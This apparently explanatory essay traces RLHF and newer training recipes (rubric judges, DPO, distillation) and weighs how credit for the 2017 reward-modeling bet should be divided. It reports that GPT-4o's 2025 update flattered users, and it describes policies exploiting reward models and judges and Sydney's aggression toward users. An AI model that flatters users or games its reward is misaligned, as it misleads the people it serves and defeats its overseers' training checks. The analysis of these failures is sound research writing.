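Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report gets grades of 4, 2 and 0. These grades convert to scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67. If the report gets full marks for format and search but half for citations, its reward is 0.33 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.73. GRPO then compares this reward with those of the policy's other reports on the same question.

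The researchers prompt an existing language model to act as the judge, giving it the report, the criterion and scoring instructions. They don't train it on anyone's opinions of such reports, so the method has a separate scorer and policy optimization but no comparisons and no reward model fitted to human judgments.

A rubric judge can also be partly trained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that varies only the judge, keeping the 4-billion-parameter policy and the 1,600 prompts the same. One judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes an assessment of each criterion and answers yes or no. The other is a frozen language model with a small added classifier that estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion. This second design is close to that of an ordinary reward model, but the classifier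 learns whether a response meets a stated requirement, while a reward model has to infer the requirements from people's choices.

How specific the rubric is makes a large difference. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared two small models trained to write research plans for machine learning, one with general guidelines plus criteria specific to each task and the other with the general guidelines alone. Model judges preferred the first model's plans 63% of the time overall and 88% of the time on meeting the task's requirements, but only 16% of the time on feasibility. The first model may have learned to promise whatever the criteria required, whether or not it was feasible.

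*DR Tulu* (2025), which also covers research agents, argues that concrete criteria reduce the effect of the judge's biases and make its scores more consistent. This is plausible for a criterion such as "gives the date of the trial", but less so for "is well written". Over-optimization is still a danger with a rubric, because a policy can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

Large developers have adopted rubrics quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and GLM-5, though the developers often document them only partly. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long conversation.

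A rubric describes part of a hard-to-define goal in ordinary language. Training with rubrics became practical once language models could read and apply the criteria. People can change a rubric by editing a sentence, whereas changing an ordinary reward model takes new comparisons. However, the treatment of anything the rubric leaves out depends on the language model applying it.

### When user ratings made GPT-4o a flatterer

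Direct human ratings still shaped a widely used model in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that the balance between them shapes how a model behaves. The update it was reviewing had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

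A thumbs-up is a human judgment of one answer, not a comparison between answers. It is the kind of good-or-bad label that KTO uses, and it comes from the person who received the answer instead of a contractor with instructions. Someone asking about a risky plan may like being told it is brilliant, and rate the answer before finding out whether the plan was any good.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

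The episode shows that OpenAI was using human ratings to train a production model and thought they had enough influence to disrupt the rest of the training recipe. It doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery, because OpenAI made other changes in the same update and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the ratings' effect. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic from pairs that no person had judged, which suggests that removing the human ratings would not have been a complete remedy.

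### Training on documents about good character

A developer can also try to align a model without any judge or score. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the company's constitution, by then a statement of how Claude should act and why. Both kinds of text made the models behave better.

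In one experiment, training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, so what it learned carried over to a different situation. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

A model can learn from documents without any of the three parts of the 2017 recipe, all of which Constitutional AI kept. The model learns to predict a text, as it did in its first training, so nobody has to compare two outputs, fit a reward model or score what the policy writes. But the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues concern misbehavior. They don't show that documents could also teach a model to give clear and useful answers, which is much of what developers use preference training for.

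### Merging specialists into one model

The newest recipes add a step that makes the parts harder to trace. DeepSeek and Nvidia first train several specialist models, for instance in math, coding or chat, and then train a single student to match them. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a specialist acts as its teacher. In Nvidia's version, each token of the response gets the score

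score = log[teacher's probability / student's probability]

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 10%. If the teacher gives it 50%, the score is log 5, or about 1.6, and training makes the student more likely to write it. If the teacher gives it 1%, the score is about −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write it.

Apart from the constant β, this is the formula for DPO's implicit reward, with the teacher as the trained policy and the student as the reference policy. The match is exact when distillation begins, because Nvidia trained the teachers from the same checkpoint the student starts from. So the student learns from a reward implicit in how far training moved each teacher from that checkpoint.

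One of Nemotron 3.5 Super's teachers specialized in chat and had learned mainly through RLHF with a generative reward model. It taught the student on 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, or about 27% overall. The reward model influences the student through this teacher and doesn't score the student's responses at this stage. The student's earlier training also included RLHF. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, and distillation entirely replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

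### The recipes side by side

The table below compares InstructGPT with six recipes from 2025 and 2026. All six come from developers that release their models' weights, and DeepSeek and Nvidia each appear twice, so the six aren't a representative sample of the industry. "Not disclosed" means the developer doesn't mention the part in its account of the training.

| Recipe | Human judges | Pairwise comparisons | Separate learned scorer | Policy optimization | Verifiable rewards |
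|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes, from rankings | Yes | Yes | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) | Not for helpfulness | Yes, by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Olmo 3* (2025) | Not for the 250,000 pairs described above | Yes, by a model or by assumption | Not for DPO | Yes | Yes |
| *Kimi K2.5* (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Generative; not disclosed whether separate | Yes | Yes |
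| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, generative | Yes | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | A few annotations | Not disclosed | No, the policy judges | Yes, in the specialists | Yes |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super model | Probably, in the preference data | Yes, by a model | Yes, generative | Yes | Yes |

All seven recipes use policy optimization, and all six recent ones also use verifiable rewards. At least five of the seven use pairwise comparisons, but it is clear in only two of those that people made the comparisons. At least four have a separate learned scorer. Only InstructGPT, the two Nvidia recipes and possibly Kimi K2.5 could count as keeping all three parts of the 2017 recipe with human judges.

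Developers use verifiable rewards to train models on math, coding and other tasks with a clear result, and use comparisons, reward models and rubrics mostly for chat, writing and other open-ended work. The order also varies. Ai2 uses comparisons before verifiable rewards, Nvidia has used RLHF both after and alongside them, and DeepSeek used preference reward models only near the end of R1's training.

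## How the credit should be divided

The newer recipes keep some parts of the 2017 method and drop others, so whether the bet paid off depends on what it was a bet on. There are three plausible answers, and a reasonable person could reject a step in each.

### The case for human judgment

1. The researchers wanted to teach AI systems goals that people can recognize but can't write down.
2. Information about such goals has to come from people's judgments.
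3. A reward model learns about the goals only from those judgments, so it saves labor but adds no information.
4. DPO trains on the same judgments without a separate reward model.
5. The bet was therefore about human judgment, and DPO's success counts as a success for the bet.

Leike and colleagues support the first premise with tasks such as answering emails or running a business, where the goal has to come from what the user intends. Swamy and colleagues support the third premise by arguing that a reward model can't add information about what people want.

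The obvious objection to the second premise is that, on simple tasks, policies trained by AI judges have done about as well as those trained by human judges, without anyone collecting new human judgments. A defender of the premise can reply that the AI judge predicts what people would say and learned to do so from human writing.

This reply has some support from the period. Christiano has said that he discussed at the time whether models might eventually predict people's judgments well enough to make new data unnecessary. In 2018, Leike and colleagues also suggested learning about human intentions from existing prose and video. They estimated that annotating every full-length film in a large online database would cost about $50 million. They thought alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people would have less to teach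 them. Language models trained on human text fit that description well.

Even so, the reply saves only a bet on human standards. Someone who bet on human comparison data in particular has done much worse.

### The case for the separate reward model

1. Leike and colleagues define reward modeling as learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy to optimize it.
2. In 2017, it cost far too much to have people reward a deep reinforcement learning system directly.
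3. A separate reward model reduced the amount of feedback enough to make training affordable.
4. The bet was therefore on the separate reward model, and DPO is a rival method.

Christiano and colleagues state the second premise in nearly these words, calling direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive".

Leike and colleagues' plan depended on a reward model, but using one wasn't its purpose. They wanted a solution to alignment to have three properties. It should keep working as agents become superhuman. It should cost no more and perform no worse than other training, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned agents instead. And it should be practical, by which they meant that it should make new systems more trustworthy than current ones without first solving every safety problem. None of these properties requires a reward model. If DPO had all three, it would have given the researchers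 what they wanted, even though they hadn't proposed it.

The cost argument also depended on the technology of the time. A fixed set of comparisons achieves much more with a language model that can already write than with an Atari agent that starts from random play.

A defender of this reading can reply that the reward model was meant to do more than save money. Leike and colleagues also expected it to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy. They contrasted this design with training "a big blob of parameters end-to-end", which is closer to what DPO does. The reply is right about the researchers' intentions, but inspecting a reward model has turned out to be a poor way to predict what a policy will do.

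Another critic, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, thought the reward model limited the method. In August 2024, he called it "just a vibe check" in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduces. He complained that a reward model favors responses that human raters tend to like, which isn't the same as solving the problem, and that developers have to stop training early because the policy learns to exploit the reward model. He also pointed out that nobody has an objective reward for summarizing an article.

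Developers have since trained models at length against answer keys, which supports Karpathy's complaint. His example, though, shows why they still use learned judges for open-ended work.

### The case for evaluation being easier than production

1. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.
2. Human comparisons take advantage of this, since a person who can't do a backflip can still recognize a good one.
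3. AI judges and answer keys take advantage of it too. A program can check the answer to a math problem that it couldn't solve.
4. The bet was therefore on evaluation being easier, and most later methods have confirmed it.

This is the only one of the three readings that makes InstructGPT and R1-Zero successes of the same idea.

The trouble is that the bet becomes very hard to lose. Leike and colleagues say that "easier" could refer to labor, effort or the number of insights required, or to something like difficulty in computer science. They also limit the assumption to "many tasks" without listing them. This leaves room for at least three different claims:

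- A person needs less effort to judge an output than to produce one.
- A neural network needs fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to write.
- A program needs less computing to check an answer than to find it.

Any of these could be false while the others are true.

One way to test the reading is to ask what could have refuted it. The main alternative in 2018 was imitation learning, which Leike and colleagues thought was unlikely to compete in the long run because even a perfect imitator is only as good as whoever it imitates. If developers were now training all their best models by imitation, most people would say the researchers had lost the bet. But evaluation might still be easier than production in that world, and imitation might simply be good enough.

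It is also hard to find anyone who disputed that judging is easier than doing. The skeptics Christiano met before 2017 said instead that human evaluation was too expensive. Leike and colleagues supported the assumption by citing a common belief among computer scientists that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. If both sides accepted the assumption, the bet can't have been about it.

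A defender could choose one of the narrower claims, which experiments can test, but the reading would then no longer cover every case. The claim about people leaves out AI judges and answer keys, the claim about neural networks leaves out answer keys, and the claim about programs leaves out human judges.

The third reading therefore better describes an assumption behind the bet than the bet itself. The dispute in 2017 was over whether a practical amount of human judgment could train a capable system. That is closest to the first reading, with the reward model as the way to keep the amount of judgment practical.

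### Why the shares depend on the rule

People who agree on what the bet was can still divide the credit differently. In this example, which uses invented values, H is human judgment, M is a separate model that scores outputs, and O is training the policy.

| Parts used | Value of the result |
|---|---|
| H | 20 |
| H and M | 50 |
| H and O | 60 |
| H, M and O | 100 |
| Any combination without H | 0 |

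H and M together are like using a reward model to pick the best of several outputs, while H and O are like DPO.

One rule is to remove each part from the full set and measure how much the value falls. Removing H lowers the value by 100, removing M lowers it by 40 and removing O lowers it by 50. These losses add up to 190, although the whole recipe is worth only 100. The parts depend on each other, so this rule counts some of the value more than once.

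Another rule is to add the parts one at a time and credit each with the increase it produces. If we start with H, then add M and then O, they get 20, 30 and 50. But reinforcement learning existed before the bet, so someone might start with O. Then O gets 0, H gets 60 and M gets 40. The shares now add up to the right total, but they depend on the order.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. There are six orders here. H adds 20 in the two orders where it comes first, 50 when only M comes before it, 60 when only O does, and 100 in the two orders where it comes last:

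(20 + 20 + 50 + 60 + 100 + 100) / 6 ≈ 58

The same calculation gives M about 18 and O about 23. These also add up to 100, apart from rounding.

Now suppose that AI judges become available, so that M and O without H are worth 80, and nothing else changes. The Shapley values move to about 32 for H, 32 for M and 37 for O. Removing H from the full recipe now lowers its value by only 20, from 100 to 80.

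Human judgment works exactly as well as before, but its share of the credit has fallen by almost half because developers now have a substitute. The 2017 values are right for judging the researchers' original choice, but a developer deciding whether to pay for human labels today should use the new ones.

No experiment has measured all the combinations for a real recipe. Zhang and colleagues come closest for two of the parts, and averaging their results in the same way gives 5.3 points to the separate reward model and 4.1 to fresh responses from the policy. All their policies learned from comparisons, directly or through a reward model, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much the judgments themselves contributed.

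### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Historical credit also depends on what other people would have done. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had mostly sped up AI development. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

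Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought ChatGPT's success showed the opposite. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF training, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same group. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He thought good dialogues for a model to imitate would have been hard to collect, and that imitation would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said.

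Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy to use, when most people hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected that imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and pointed to the modest differences between OpenAI's FeedME model and its RLHF successor.

They were partly talking about different parts of the recipe. Habryka compared a complete product with a language model without that training, so his claim covers human judgment, the reward model and policy optimization together. Christiano's claim about imitation covers only the reward model and reinforcement learning, because imitation still uses people's examples or ratings. If H alone were worth 90 in the invented example instead of 20, Habryka might still say that the complete recipe was worth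 100, while Christiano might say that M and O had added only 10 of that.

They also disagreed about the facts. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively toward users. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, this suggested that imitation wasn't good enough for a commercial product. But another reader pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even the FeedME model didn't, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, but it is a reminder that two models can score similarly on ordinary tasks and still behave very differently when users try to provoke them.

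In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning (RL). But he said it would have taken several rounds of training in which people edited the model's own outputs, not just one round on human-written answers. He said this process "looks a bit more like RL".

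Schulman's alternative supports part of each side's case. It has no reward model and no reinforcement learning, so neither was strictly necessary. But people still have to respond to what the current model writes, doing by hand some of the work a reward model would do. By his account, repeated human correction of new outputs was the hardest thing to remove.

Schulman also gave some credit to the chat format. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had asked labelers to judge whether a model completed a text helpfully, which confused the labelers and the model. In a chat, though, people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. The improvement came from asking labelers a better question. That is part of collecting human data, but it has little to do with whether labelers compare outputs.

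The claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF affects how much credit there is to divide among the parts. If the complete recipe is worth 100 a year and the researchers made it available six months early, they deserve credit for 50, however we split it. One reader objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had done no good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. He thought it was good to steer developers away from a collection of hacks and toward a clean method with a reward function they could adjust. That particular benefit depends on having an explicit reward.

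By the end of the exchange, Habryka and Christiano were closer on ChatGPT itself. Habryka had been counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano said he could probably accept $10 billion as a share of that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

The bet may also have had an indirect effect that neither estimate includes. Amodei later said that he and his colleagues scaled up language models because earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". If so, the plan to use human feedback helped produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 before anyone knew how well the method would work on them. Some critics regard this as the plan's most harmful result. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because Amodei's team also wanted to forecast AI progress and other people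 at OpenAI were already working on larger language models. Any credit or blame for it belongs to the researchers' ambition to have people teach language models, not to the technical merits of a reward model.

### How the bet could have been written in advance

The researchers could have prevented much of this confusion by writing down a separate prediction for each part. A useful prediction would describe the effect of changing only one part and specify a judge, a measure of success, and a date. The predictions below are invented, but anyone could have written them in 2018 without knowing about DPO or ChatGPT. In each, people who had no role in the training would judge the outputs.

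| Subject | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human judgment | A model trained on human comparisons will beat one ten times as large that only imitates people | True for summaries of Reddit posts, by 2020 |
| Human judges | Given the same pairs of outputs, a policy trained on human labels will win at least 55% of the time against one trained on AI labels | False for summaries and helpful dialogue |
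| Separate reward model | Given the same comparisons and the same source of responses, adding a separate reward model will raise the win rate by at least 3 points | True for one small model, though another model did the judging; unsettled for large ones |
| Policy optimization | Reinforcement learning will beat picking the best of at least 64 responses with the same reward model | Mixed |
| Easier evaluation | A separate reward model will help less on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing | True in two small tests that also have other explanations, with a model or a formula as the judge |

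The 2018 researchers might have added a prediction about the weakness that worried them most, that a policy would eventually exploit any reward model that people stopped correcting. Experiments with Atari games and language models have repeatedly shown this.

People could also have attached a probability to each prediction. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

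Suppose that two researchers both say in 2018 that reward modeling will work. Both give a 90% chance to the prediction about learning from human judgment. For the prediction about a separate reward model, the first gives 50% and the second gives 90%. If the first prediction comes true and the second fails, the penalties are

first researcher: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.26

second researcher: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 0.82

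The first researcher bet only on human judgment, while the second bet on a separate reward model. If both predictions come true, the first still gets a credit of 0.26, but the second gets only 0.02.
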